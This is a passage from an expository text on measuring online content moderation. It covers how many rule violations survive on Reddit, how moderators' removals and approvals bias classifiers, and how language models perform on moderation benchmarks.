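In the running example, 6.0 percent of all comments break the rule, compared with 5.5 percent of surviving comments and 1.8 percent of comments a moderator approved (6 of 340). Approval is therefore much stronger evidence than survival that a comment follows the rule. But outsiders can't see approvals, so someone has to read surviving comments and judge them to find out how many real violations survive.

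### How many violations survive

Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) did this for 97 of the most popular subreddits in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*. They looked for violations of eight macro norms, which are norms that moderators enforce in nearly all large subreddits. The eight forbid personal attacks, misogynistic or vulgar slurs, bigotry, inflammatory political claims, links to pornography, attacks on Reddit or its communities, abuse of moderators, and telling people they are too sensitive.

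Most comments break none of these norms, so Park and colleagues used classifiers to choose which comments to read instead of reading a random sample. They took the removed comments that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected in 2016 and 2017, added an equal number of surviving comments, and trained one classifier per subreddit to tell the two apart. The average F1 score was 0.72, which is too low to trust any single classifier. But the researchers ran all 97 classifiers on every comment and flagged a comment only if at least 80 predicted removal.

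To check this threshold, one of the researchers read 1,000 comments. Violations made up 28 percent of the comments on which at least 90 classifiers agreed, 9.5 percent of those with 80 to 84, and 1 percent of those below 80.

Crowd workers then judged a sample of the flagged comments, 32 per subreddit for the earlier period and eight for a later one. The workers had first passed a test on comments with known answers. Three of them judged each sampled comment, and the majority decided. Only about one flagged comment in five was a violation.

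The subreddit r/videos shows how the pieces fit together. The classifiers flagged about 25 percent of its surviving comments, and about 20 percent of those were violations. Adding the 1 percent of violations among unflagged comments gives

0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0575,

or 5.75 percent. About 13 percent of these violations are in comments the classifiers did not flag, so their recall on r/videos is roughly 0.87. The paper gives a recall of 0.99, apparently because it treats the 1 percent as the share of violations that the classifiers missed. The slip doesn't affect the estimate of how common violations are, since the calculation includes the unflagged ones.

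Every number in that sum comes from a sample, so Park and colleagues measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats a calculation many times on data redrawn at random from the original sample. Each redraw can include some items more than once and leave others out. They redrew both the comments and the workers' verdicts 1,000 times, took the median result as their estimate, and used the middle 95 percent of results as the interval. For r/videos alone, the interval ran from 2.2 to 9.2 percent. The interval for 97 subreddits combined was much narrower.

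From May 2016 to March 2017, 6.25 percent of surviving comments were violations (interval 5.36 to 7.13), compared with 4.28 percent (interval 2.50 to 6.26) in the last three weeks of December 2020. These numbers come from the paper's abstract and results; its introduction gives 6.39 and 4.44 percent. The researchers also had workers judge samples of removed comments, and concluded that moderators had removed 4.86 percent of violations in the first period and 10.54 percent in the second. The running example, in which moderators remove 9 percent of violations and 5.5 percent of survivors break the rule, falls between the two periods.

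The earlier removal rate is probably a little too low, because the collection of removed comments left out replies to other removed comments. Park and colleagues' figures imply about 15.8 million surviving violations and 0.8 million removed ones. But even if all 1.05 million omitted replies had been violations, moderators would still have removed only about one violation in ten.

Moderators removed some kinds of violation much more often than others. In the earlier period they removed 34.5 percent of pornographic links and 26.2 percent of comments abusing moderators, but only 4.3 percent of inflammatory political claims and 4.1 percent of misogynistic or vulgar slurs. By 2020 the rate for pornographic links had reached 45 percent, and bigotry was also among the most heavily moderated kinds. These differences may reflect how easily violations are found as well as how much moderators object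 to them. AutoModerator can recognise a pornographic site by its address, and people who abuse moderators are often writing to someone who can remove the comment. Personal attacks, which can use almost any words, made up nearly half of the surviving violations in the earlier period and 62 percent in 2020.

### Missed or tolerated

Park and colleagues' method would give the same result for the strict and lenient communities in the running example, even though the lenient community's moderators had read most of the surviving violations and let them stand. The crowd workers' verdicts can't distinguish the two cases. The workers did not moderate the subreddits concerned, they saw each comment without its thread, and in a pilot they typically spent about ten seconds on it. Some of the violations that moderators seem to have missed may be comments they would have tolerated.

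Differences between subreddits suggest that some violations survive because the community tolerates them. Violations made up 14.5 percent of surviving comments on r/politics and 0.9 percent on r/AskHistorians. Inflammatory political claims are hard to avoid on a forum about politics, and Park and colleagues note that some subreddits explicitly permit vulgar or sexual comments. Readers did not seem to mind the violations much. In the earlier period, a surviving violation received on average 7.3 more upvotes than downvotes, compared with 10.3 for comments in general.

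But tolerance in political and adult subreddits can't explain most of the result. Without those 17 subreddits, violations still made up 5.26 percent of surviving comments. Subreddits with more moderators per comment also had fewer surviving violations, which is what one would expect if moderators were missing them for lack of time. (A strict community might also recruit more moderators, so this is only suggestive.)

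Asking moderators gives more direct evidence. *Crossmod* (Chandrasekharan, Gandhi and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that recommends comments for removal. Four moderators reviewed comments from existing threads that the tool had scored, in two subreddits with over 10 million subscribers each. They said they would have removed 95.3 percent of the comments it flagged, yet 98.3 percent of these were still online. The existing system had therefore left up about 94 percent of the flagged comments even though a moderator would have removed them.

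That strongly suggests that moderators had missed these comments. But the test involved only four moderators, who could choose "remove" without having to answer the author's complaint. The tool also selected comments that a classifier had rated as bad. I wouldn't generalize to every subreddit, but blatant violations in very large communities probably survive mostly because nobody reviewed them, while tolerance probably explains more of the surviving vulgarity and political abuse.

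The total number of rule-breaking comments could be higher than Park and colleagues' estimate, because they did not count violations of local rules, such as a joke in a subreddit that forbids jokes, or comments that are offensive only within a particular conversation.

### What moderators approve

Public moderation logs let researchers compare approved comments directly with the rest. Samory did this for 49 English-language subreddits, each with at least 100 approved and 100 removed comments. He compared the comments' toxicity, as scored by Google's Perspective software, and their use of words from categories such as anger and swearing. Each comment was measured against its own subreddit's average, so that a rough-spoken community would not distort the results.

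Approved comments were angrier and more toxic than unreviewed ones, with more swearing and sexual references. On most of these measures, they were closer to removed comments. They seem to resemble removed comments more in tone than in content, since a comparison of the comments' meaning found no consistent pattern across subreddits. Readers gave approved comments the highest scores of the three groups.

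The resemblance makes sense because comments mostly reach moderators through reports and filters, so most approved comments had already been flagged. In one of Samory's examples, a moderator approved the comment "Time for the mods to delete every single post again," which Park and colleagues' crowd workers might have classed as abuse of moderators. However, Samory's subreddits had chosen to publish their logs, so their moderators may tolerate more criticism than most.

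Samory then tested how a classifier performs without approved comments in its training data. Developers commonly train moderation classifiers on removed comments and comments that are still online, but nearly all the comments still online are unreviewed (9,600 of 9,940 in the running example). Samory trained simple word-frequency classifiers, some on removed and unreviewed comments and others on removed and approved comments, with equal numbers of each kind. The results are medians.

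| Trained on removed comments and | Accuracy on removed and unreviewed | Accuracy on removed and approved | Acceptable comments kept in the unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed comments | 74% | 58% | 46% of approved |
| Approved comments | 60% | 66% | 59% of unreviewed |

The classifiers trained on unreviewed comments do best on their own test, but they keep only 46 percent of the comments that moderators approved, less than the 50 percent that random guessing would keep.

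The equation for removals helps explain this. Moderators have looked at both removed and approved comments, but not at unreviewed ones. A classifier trained to separate removed from unreviewed comments can therefore do well by learning P(reviewed | *x*), the probability that a comment gets reviewed, while learning little about what moderators do next. A current language model would presumably beat Samory's classifiers on both tests. But if its training data treats every unreviewed comment as acceptable and contains hardly any approvals, it may learn the same wrong distinction more accurately. Park and colleagues trained their classifiers on similar data, and without the crowd workers they would have counted five times as many of the flagged comments as violations.

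For researchers without access to approvals, Samory looked for unreviewed comments that could stand in for approved ones. The best substitutes were comments with very low scores and comments that closely resembled removed ones. Training on them raised the share of approved comments that the classifiers kept from 46 percent to 54 and 53 percent, respectively. Overall accuracy rose by only one point, to 59 percent, so the classifiers must have missed more of the removed comments, which offset most of the improvement. Choosing highly toxic comments was the worst strategy, probably because many were violations that no moderator had seen.

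### How many survivors it takes

One surviving comment is weak evidence that a community permits comments of its kind, but many of them can be strong evidence. Suppose moderators remove a forbidden kind of comment with probability *r*, independently each time. The chance that *n* such comments all survive is

P(all *n* survive) = (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

In the running example *r* is 0.09, and it takes 32 surviving comments without a single removal to bring this chance below 5 percent.

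The number of comments an outsider needs to see depends heavily on the kind of comment. At the removal rates that Park and colleagues estimated for 2016 and 2017, seven pornographic links would all survive about 5 percent of the time. Seven vulgar slurs would all survive 74 percent of the time, and it would take 71 to bring that down to 5 percent. An outsider who finds seven pornographic links and no removals therefore has fairly good evidence that the subreddit allows them, but the same finding for slurs is almost no evidence. These rates are averages that include some permissive subreddits, so the number needed would probably be lower in a subreddit that forbids slurs.

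The calculation also assumes that the comments survived independently. Seventy-one slurs in one quiet thread that nobody reported are closer to one observation than to 71. The calculation requires an estimate of *r* too, which can't come from the surviving comments alone. A later section covers the statistical methods for this.

### Drafts that nobody posts

Even a complete record of approvals and removals would leave out what people decided not to post. In *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, Das and Kramer (2013) measured part of this self-censorship among 3.9 million English-speaking users in the United States and Britain over 17 days in July 2012. They counted a post or comment as self-censored if someone typed at least five characters and did not share it within ten minutes.

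By this measure, 71 percent of users withheld something at least once. They withheld 33 percent of the posts they started and 13 percent of the comments. The rate was highest for posts to groups, at 38 percent, compared with 25 percent for posts on a friend's page.

Only some of these drafts can have been held back because of norms. Das and Kramer recorded that someone had typed but not what they typed, so nobody can sort the drafts by the rule they might have broken. They cite a diary study in which 18 Facebook users gave their reasons for holding back. Some wanted to avoid offending people or starting an argument, which suggests a norm. Others worried about boring their friends or found the mobile app inconvenient. The measure also misses anyone who decided against a remark before typing it, and it counts a post as held back if the writer spent eleven minutes on it before sharing it.

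Facebook users were also writing to friends and family under their own names, so the percentages may not carry over to Reddit. Still, the figures show that abandoned drafts can far outnumber removals. On r/ChangeMyView, moderators removed only about 0.5 percent of comments.

### What happens when enforcement becomes visible

Moderators can discourage violations by announcing the rules. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) describes a randomised experiment on r/science, which then had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 moderators. For 29 days, a program placed a notice at the top of some discussions. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice. The moderators arranged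 not to see which discussions had the notice, so it could not influence how strict they were.

Across 2,190 discussions, the notice increased the share of newcomer comments that complied with the rules by about 8 percentage points, from 52.5 percent. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70 percent. As a rough estimate from these averages, moderators would remove about 48 of every 100 newcomer comments in a discussion without the notice. With the notice, there would be 170 comments, and moderators would remove about 67. A researcher counting removals would therefore find about 40 percent more in the discussions where newcomers followed the rules better.

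In the Post Guidance experiment described earlier, removals fell as compliance improved. In an early analysis of r/science, Matias (2016) found that the notice increased removals across all comments by 36 percent in ordinary discussions but reduced them by 29 percent in question-and-answer sessions with scientists, where far fewer newcomers commented. There were only 24 of these sessions, their notice was longer and worded differently, and Matias had not planned the comparison. Still, the number of removals depends on how many people take part as well as on how they behave.

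The experiment could not establish whether the notice changed how people commented or who chose to comment. If people who would have joked read the notice and left, the surviving comments would look more serious even though nobody had learned to write differently.

Removing a comment may also affect what its author does next. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examines this using 22,788 removals on r/ChangeMyView between January 2015 and March 2018. People may break a rule when they are angriest and then calm down anyway, so the researchers used delays in moderation to separate the effect of removal from this change. About 40 percent of removals came more than two hours after the comment, and some authors kept commenting in the meantime. For each of these authors, the researchers compared the last comment before the removal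 with the first one after it, then subtracted the change over the same period in a similar author whose own removal was still to come.

Moderators removed fewer of the comments that people wrote just after a removal, both in the same discussion and elsewhere on the subreddit. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that removal made people comply more. But the result may partly reflect moderators' attention. A moderator who comes to remove one comment may look through the author's other recent comments, and can remove only those already posted. The comparison authors had posted both comments before the moderator arrived, so the moderator could remove either. The removal rate could therefore drop after a moderator's visit even if nobody behaved any better. Removal had no significant effect on swearing, which can be measured whether or not a moderator notices it.

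*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) largely avoids this problem because Facebook's software scores every comment. The study analysed 412 million comments, comparing those that scored just above the threshold for automatic deletion with those just below it. People whose comments were deleted had fewer later comments hidden or deleted. They also posted less at first, but their activity gradually recovered while the improvement in compliance lasted.

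In discussions with 20 or fewer comments, other participants broke fewer rules as well. They could not see that Facebook had deleted anything, so fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation. Presumably they had one less provocation to answer. An early removal can therefore prevent later violations that an outsider could otherwise have observed.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that people whose comments moderators had removed were somewhat more likely than others to stop participating in r/ChangeMyView. Neither people who left in annoyance nor those who stayed but changed how they posted have further removals in the data.

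### How deterrence erases the evidence

The better a rule works, the fewer violations there are for moderators to remove. Suppose members of the example community would post 600 violations if moderators never removed any, and that each percentage point added to the probability of removal, *p*, deters 1 percent of them. The expected number of removals is then

600 × (1 − *p*) × *p*.

Moderators remove 49 violations when *p* is 0.09, 150 when it is 0.50, and 49 again when it is 0.91. Real deterrence is unlikely to follow a straight line, but removals will rise and then fall whenever near-certain removal deters nearly everyone. A low count can therefore mean that moderators hardly enforce a rule or that they enforce it extremely well.

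Deterrence also changes the log's contents. In the running example, 54 of the 60 removals are correct. If members learn the rule and post 60 violations instead of 600, moderators who work as before will remove about five of them. They will still remove six acceptable comments by mistake, so more than half of the removals will be wrong. If members stop breaking the rule altogether, the log will contain only mistakes, and a classifier trained on it would learn the moderators' errors as if they were the norm.

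Surviving comments are of limited help in finding unwritten rules, because people also avoid subjects that don't interest them. A knitting forum with no posts about firearms may forbid them, or its members may never have wanted to write one. Newcomers' removed comments are more useful, because newcomers have had less time to learn the norms and can still break one that regular members no longer do. On r/science, nearly half of newcomers' comments broke the rules when no notice was posted.

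### How evasion distorts the evidence

Some people respond to a filter by rewording their posts. Srinivasan and colleagues summarise a 2016 study of what happened after Instagram banned 17 tags that people used to promote eating disorders. The posts stayed online, but searches for those tags returned nothing. Users invented variant spellings, which became more common than the originals and accompanied more disturbing content. The study's title, *#Thyghgapp*, is one such variant of "thigh gap".

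Suppose the example community's moderators set a filter to remove every comment containing a certain slur, which appears in 200 of the 600 violations. In 50 of these cases the commenter gives up, and in the other 150 the commenter respells the word. The respelled comments escape the filter and face only the ordinary 9 percent chance of removal, so about 14 are removed and 136 survive. The moderators object equally to both spellings, but an outsider would see the original removed every time and the variant left up 91 percent of the time, and would naturally conclude that the group forbids the first and tolerates the second.

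Evasion also makes it harder to interpret the studies of r/ChangeMyView and Facebook. Both studies measured rule-breaking by whether later comments were removed or hidden, so someone who had learned to insult people without getting caught would count as reformed.

Comparing removal rates can expose the evasion. In the running example, moderators remove 0.6 percent of all comments, so a spelling with a 9 percent removal rate stands out, even though most comments containing it survive. But this works only if many people use the same variant. If every author invents a different spelling, each one appears only once or twice, and the outsider has to recognise them as the same word before calculating a removal rate.

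## Learning rules from removals

A removed comment shows what moderators did in one case. Inferring a rule from many cases requires finding what the removed comments have in common that the surviving ones lack. Researchers usually train a classifier on both kinds and then examine what it has learned. A classifier that predicts removals well can help moderators, but it doesn't provide an explicit rule, and it may rely on features that moderators would call irrelevant.

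### One classifier per community

Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of their 100 subreddits, using the subreddit's own removed comments and an equal number of randomly chosen surviving comments. These simple classifiers represented a comment by averaging numerical codes for its words and short phrases. Their mean F1 score was 0.714. When half the test comments are removals, flagging everything gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and so an F1 score of 0.67. If the researchers calculated F1 for the removed comments, as is usual, their classifiers did only a little better than that.

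The researchers then ran each subreddit's classifier on every removed comment in the collection, including those from other subreddits. Each output predicts what that subreddit's moderators would have done if someone had posted the comment there. The researchers grouped the subreddits whose classifiers gave similar predictions. Grouping the comments by their wording would have been simpler, but it would mostly have sorted them by subject, because comments removed from a basketball forum, for example, are usually about basketball.

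This produced ten clusters. Four contain a single subreddit each, and the largest contains 43, including r/The_Donald, r/hillaryclinton, r/depression and r/aww. Another contains 22, including strictly moderated forums such as r/science and r/AskHistorians.

To find macro norms, the researchers took the comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would remove. For each cluster, they calculated a ratio for every comment:

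(share of classifiers inside the cluster that would remove it) / (share of classifiers outside that would remove it).

They kept the 1 percent of comments with the highest ratios, which the cluster's moderators would supposedly remove and most others would leave up. A topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, sorted each set into ten topics. Three researchers independently read ten comments from each topic, wrote down the norm that the comments seemed to break, then settled their differences. They could not name a norm for 32 of the 100 topics.

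The other topics yielded eight macro norms, which an earlier section listed, along with 21 meso norms and 15 micro norms. Some of the narrower ones are surprising:

| Type | What moderators would remove | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Meso | Comments that only say thanks | A mixed cluster of 18 subreddits; r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool |
| Meso | Jokes and personal reactions | The cluster with r/science and r/AskHistorians |
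| Meso | Conceding that someone has made a good point | r/churning, r/nosleep, r/pokemontrades and r/NSFW_GIF |
| Meso | Excessive hedging | The cluster of 43 |
| Micro | High-school science theories | r/askscience |
| Micro | Guessing at other people's motives | r/BlackPeopleTwitter |

Chandrasekharan and colleagues suggest that a thank-you matters to the two people involved but is clutter to everyone else following the discussion. That is plausible, and the same norm also appeared separately in r/AskReddit and r/askscience.

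All of these norms, however, are inferred from classifiers' predictions. The example for a norm against trading items is an offer to swap Pokémon, but none of the six subreddits in that norm's cluster is about Pokémon, so their classifiers were probably trained on few comments like it. Picking the most extreme 1 percent of ratios also favours comments that several weak classifiers happen to misjudge in the same way. The stranger norms are best treated as guesses to check against what each subreddit's moderators removed.

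### Unseen violations and passive norms

Chandrasekharan and colleagues point out that moderators never see some violations, which then enter the training data as acceptable comments. These mislabeled comments do limited harm in a balanced sample. Suppose a classifier for the running example trains on the 60 removed comments and 60 random survivors. Of the removed comments, 54 break the rule, compared with about three of the survivors, so the contrast is still strong. The problem is worse for kinds of violation that moderators hardly ever catch, because those are nearly as common among the survivors as among the removals.

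Passive norms are a more serious problem. Chandrasekharan and colleagues give the example of a subreddit whose members would object to spoilers for a television show, though nobody has ever posted one. Neither half of the training data contains a spoiler, so the classifier can only label one by its other features, such as its length or a swear word.

Running each classifier on other communities' removals doesn't solve this. It tests the classifier on comments that nobody posts in its own subreddit, but the classifier has no relevant examples to draw on. It might flag the spoiler because the subreddit's moderators remove short comments, or pass it because the characters' names are unfamiliar. The removals can't show whether either answer is right.

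Evidence from similar communities is more helpful. If moderators of dozens of other television forums remove spoilers, moderators of a new one probably would too. A language model could make the same guess from its general knowledge of forums. Both inferences assume that this community resembles the others, and its own removals don't support that assumption.

### Using moderators' stated reasons

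Most removal data doesn't show which rule a comment broke. For *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for removals that a moderator had explained in a public reply by citing a rule's number or quoting its text. They recovered about 20,000 of the removed comments, along with the conversation before each one, and added about 32,000 comments that moderators had left up under the same posts. They sorted the rules into nine types, such as incivility, spam and formatting.

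Only 55 percent of the removed comments broke rules against incivility or hate speech. Software that detects only toxic language therefore misses many of the comments moderators remove. Google's Perspective missed 42 percent of all violations, even after the researchers tuned its threshold for each type of rule.

They then trained classifiers that used different amounts of context. The best reached an average F1 score of 0.786. Adding the subreddit's name to the comment improved the results for every type of rule, while adding the earlier conversation helped with only some types.

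One example shows how seeing the subreddit's name helped the classifier. A commenter on r/classicwow, a forum about the game World of Warcraft, called someone a "stupid idiot". The classifier that saw only the comment labelled it harassment. The one that also saw the subreddit's name labelled it incivility, which matched the moderator's explanation. The subreddit had no separate rule on harassment, so its moderators cited the civility rule for both harassment and incivility. The second classifier had learned how this community categorizes violations. That is useful for drafting an explanation to the commenter, but it doesn't show whether r/classicwow tolerates more insults than other forums.

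The conversation helped in cases such as a comment that gave a link and said only that the commenter had found "it". On its own, this could be a formatting violation. But the commenter had just asked where to buy a product, which made the link look like an advertisement, and the moderator had cited a rule against merchandise and spam.

Moderators explain some removals publicly and make others silently, so public explanations are a selective source. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2025) note in *Asking For It* that these explanations also cover only the few rules in each community that moderators happened to cite. They turned to Lemmy, a network of Reddit-like communities whose public logs record removals and moderators' reasons, often with the original text. They could also retrieve the rules that applied at the time of each removal. Their data contain 19,016 removed comments and 21,518 surviving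 ones from 413 communities.

Their best model scores a comment against each of the community's rules and picks the rule that fits best. It reached a macro-F1 of about 0.87 on the simpler question of whether a comment was removed at all. A basic word-frequency classifier also did fairly well, scoring 0.76 at recognising the surviving comments.

A second model picks out the text of the broken rule from the community's full list. To discourage it from memorising the list, the researchers shuffled and renumbered the rules during training and left one out at random. They also tested both models on 20 communities and 20 rules absent from their training data. Both models still outperformed earlier ones on most types of rule, but their scores fell. A model that had only learned to read and apply rules should do about as well on new rules as on familiar ones, so the drop suggests that their success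 came partly from memorising what particular communities remove.

### Scoring phrases

In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tried to make the learned criteria visible by scoring how strongly short phrases predict removal. They trained one model per subreddit on the removed comments that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected in 2016 and 2017, plus an equal number of unremoved comments from an archive.

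An ordinary classifier gives one score to a whole comment, which leaves open which words were responsible. Kim and colleagues instead cut each training comment into two parts. One part is a run of words chosen at random, and the other is everything else, with a marker where the run was. The model, which is based on a small language model called BERT, scores each part without seeing the other. Writing *d*₁ and *d*₂ for how far each part points towards removal, the prediction for the whole comment is

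P(removed) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*d*₁ + *d*₂)).

Training adjusts the model until these predictions match what the moderators did. Because the cut falls in a different place each time, the model has to give sensible scores to pieces of any length, and a harmless piece should end up with a score near zero. After training, the researchers can score a phrase by itself. If "a stupid question" has a score of 2, its probability of removal is 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 0.88.

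They compared this model with a standard BERT classifier trained on the same removals, and with ChatGPT, which had no such training:

| Model | F1, average of 97 subreddits | F1, r/fantasyfootball |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on each subreddit's removals | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Phrase model, comment in two parts | 0.80 | not given |
| Phrase model, three words at a time | 0.69 | not given |
| ChatGPT, told the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.32 |
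| ChatGPT, also given its rules | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Flagging everything (calculated) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The model predicted removals almost as well when the comment was split, but much worse when it was limited to three words at a time. Short phrases therefore contain only part of the information that predicts removal.

On r/fantasyfootball, where people discuss imaginary teams of real players, ChatGPT scored 0.32, which means it missed roughly four out of five removals. The phrases that most distinguished this subreddit included "should I use" and "thinking about starting", which people write when they want advice about their own team. An outsider would see nothing objectionable in such a question. The written rules helped ChatGPT here, but it still did much worse than a small model that had seen past removals.

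These results probably understate what written rules can do. Kim and colleagues tested only 100 comments per subreddit and picked r/fantasyfootball because the gap there was among the largest. Reddit's interface supplies only a community's current rules, so ChatGPT probably judged comments from 2016 and 2017 by later rules. The prompts also differed. Given only the subreddit's name, ChatGPT had to predict whether moderators would delete the comment, but given the rules, it had to decide whether the comment was prohibited. ChatGPT also had to answer in a single word, and the version tested is now old.

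### Rule or correlate

A phrase can predict removal without being what moderators object to. Kim and colleagues found that the word "mod" (moderator) had an average score of 0.68, and a score above 0.9 in 12 subreddits. Abusing moderators breaks a macro norm, so the classifiers might have learned to recognise abuse or just to flag the word. The researchers had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned mods without criticising them, and 16 of 60 classifiers flagged all 50.

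Kim and colleagues then checked real comments and found that in 16 percent of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90 percent of the comments that mentioned "mod". They suggest that many communities may tolerate hardly any discussion of moderators. But the 90 percent figure seems to come from their balanced data, in which half of all comments are removals, while they estimate that moderators actually remove about 5 percent of comments. After correcting for this difference, a 90 percent removal rate in the balanced data would become about 32 percent, which is still high but would mean that most comments mentioning mods stay up.

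Other phrases seem to indicate a topic. In r/Games, "San Francisco" and "Utah" had unusually high scores, probably because comments that mention them are off topic. "Trump" scored 1.00 there but only 0.58 in r/politics. The comments date from the months around the 2016 American election, and a classifier trained on them might still flag the name years after the discussion had changed.

A subject can also predict removal just because it attracts reports. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 comments in the running example are about politics. Political comments break the rule as often as others, 6 percent of the time, but members report them more often.

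| | Political | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 600 | 9,400 |
| Violations | 36 | 564 |
| Violations reviewed | 20 | 40 |
| Violations removed | 18 | 36 |
| Share of comments removed | 3.0% | 0.4% |

Leaving aside mistaken removals, a political comment is nearly eight times as likely to be removed as any other. In balanced training data, about 85 percent of the political comments would be removed ones. A classifier would learn that politics is nearly forbidden, even though the moderators remove 90 percent of the violations they review in both political and other comments.

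Comparing removed comments with approved ones would expose this mistake. Taking both from the same discussion, as Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues did, also helps, because they then usually concern the same subject. But if a community forbids a subject and moderators remove every comment on it, there will be no approved comments on that subject to compare.

Neither method helps with a filter for a banned word, because the word does cause the removal and the classifier is right to flag it. But moderators may have banned the word because people used it to taunt newcomers. In that case, the norm is against taunting newcomers, whatever words people use, and the filter's removals alone aren't enough to infer it.

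### Written rules and past decisions

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can apply a community's rules without training on its removals. It uses 13,371 pairs of comments from 1,989 subreddits. The two comments in each pair come from the same discussion, but a moderator replied to only one of them, citing a rule. The model receives one comment at a time, along with the community's rules, and has to choose the rule that the comment broke or "No rules broken".

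GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, was right 57.7 percent of the time at best. Kachwala and colleagues call this only slightly better than always answering "No rules broken", which would be right 50 percent of the time. The comparison is harsh, though, because the constant answer never finds a violation. GPT-5.2 identified the exact rule for 43 percent of the violating comments and correctly labelled 72 percent of the others as compliant.

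Accuracy was highest for rules that are similar everywhere, at 69 percent for civility and 63 percent for self-promotion. It was only 44 percent for relevance and 43 percent for low-effort comments. Adding the conversation, the original post and labels for who was speaking raised overall accuracy by less than three percentage points.

Some of the errors are debatable. In a discussion of a hotel development on r/santamonica, a commenter told another user "You must work for Dell" and called a third person a "right wing a-hole". GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other redditors, while the moderator had cited a more specific rule against calling people paid shills. The comment arguably broke both, but the test accepts only the rule the moderator cited.

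Some of the test's labels may also be wrong. Moderators may never have read the comments labeled compliant, and the rules date from November 2025, while the comments are all from before March 2023. The collection leaves out violations whose text was missing from the archive, and moderators often remove serious offences without explanation, so mild violations are probably overrepresented. The 57.7 percent is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would handle a real moderation queue, and newer models may do better.

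Past decisions can show how moderators interpret a vague rule. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested this on the same comments with two models, Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text but return a choice with a probability instead of a written answer. For each comment, a search program found the five most similar earlier comments from the same subreddit and the moderators' decisions on them. The models were given all the community's rules, with or without these precedents.

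| | Rules only | Rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, six largest communities | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Jev, full test set | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Laya, six largest communities | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Laya, full test set | 35.8% | 37.1% |

In the six largest communities, precedents raised the share of violations for which Jev found the exact rule from 37 to 62 percent. Its accuracy on compliant comments hardly changed, so it wasn't just flagging more comments.

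The improvement was much smaller on the full test set, probably because many communities had few earlier decisions or none. Only 861 of the 1,989 subreddits appear in the part of the data that supplied precedents, so about 40 percent of the test pairs had no precedent. Laya hardly benefited even where precedents were plentiful, so a model also has to be good enough to use them.

Jev scored even higher in the six communities, at 72.5 percent, when it was given precedents but no written rules. But that version could choose only "No rules broken" or a rule that appeared among the precedents, which made the question easier. On the full test set, it scored 58.3 percent but found the right rule for only 26.5 percent of violations. When none of the precedents were violations, "No rules broken" was the only answer available.

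Mazzoni and Failla also used sentences labelled under Facebook's hate-speech policy, which the dataset divides into 41 parts. When Jev saw the name and description of every part, it gave the exact answer 29.4 percent of the time, and adding precedents raised this to 51.6 percent. In another version, they removed the descriptions and replaced the names with arbitrary codes, so Jev saw only similar sentences and the code attached to each. It still scored 52.5 percent, again with fewer answers to choose from. Jev could thus match cases to a category without being told what the category forbids.

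Precedents don't always work better than written rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared the two on random Bluesky posts, and the best model had an F1 score of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with examples. Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long and includes detailed exceptions. Precedents can add far more to a vague subreddit rule such as "Be nice".

*Case as Judge* (2026) labels a new post by a vote among stored cases. Each case that is similar enough to the post counts as one vote for its own label, and no language model makes the final decision. This avoids a problem with language models, whose answers can change when a policy's wording changes slightly. Alipour and colleagues tried 11 prompts on four models and found that larger models were less sensitive to such changes. *CHAIRO* (2026) instead uses a model to find cases similar to the new post, write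 an explicit rule from what they have in common, and apply that rule. Moderators can read such a rule and object to it, which they can't do with a vote. But what the cases have in common may still be only a correlate of removal, such as a subject that attracts reports.

### What balanced tests hide

Most of these tests contain about as many violations or removals as other comments, whereas real communities have far fewer. If *π* is the share of comments that moderators remove, *r* the classifier's recall and *f* the share of surviving comments that it wrongly flags, then

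precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose a classifier has a precision and recall of 0.81 on a balanced test, in line with the F1 score of Kim and colleagues' BERT classifier. It then wrongly flags 19 percent of survivors. If *r* and *f* stay the same, its performance at lower removal rates is as follows:

| Share of comments removed | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, balanced test | 0.81 | 0.81 |
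| 5%, Kim and colleagues' estimate for Reddit | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 1.8%, English comments in Ye and colleagues' data | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.6%, running example | 0.03 | 0.05 |

At a removal rate of 5 percent, more than four out of five alarms are false. The classifier hasn't become any worse at telling the two kinds of comment apart. Moderators could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but they would then miss more violations. (Some false alarms would also turn out to be violations that no moderator had seen.)

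The Bluesky study shows the same contrast with recent models. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, all four models scored 0.92. The researchers agreed with 84 percent of these labels, so flagging every post would have scored 0.91. Gemini 3.5, the best of the four on random posts, appears to have flagged about two-thirds of the labelled posts that the researchers considered safe, judging by its precision and recall.

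The four models scored between 0.41 and 0.60 on 1,000 random posts, of which the researchers judged only 27 harmful. Gemini found about 18 of the 27 and wrongly flagged about 15 others. These scores are imprecise because so few posts were harmful, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

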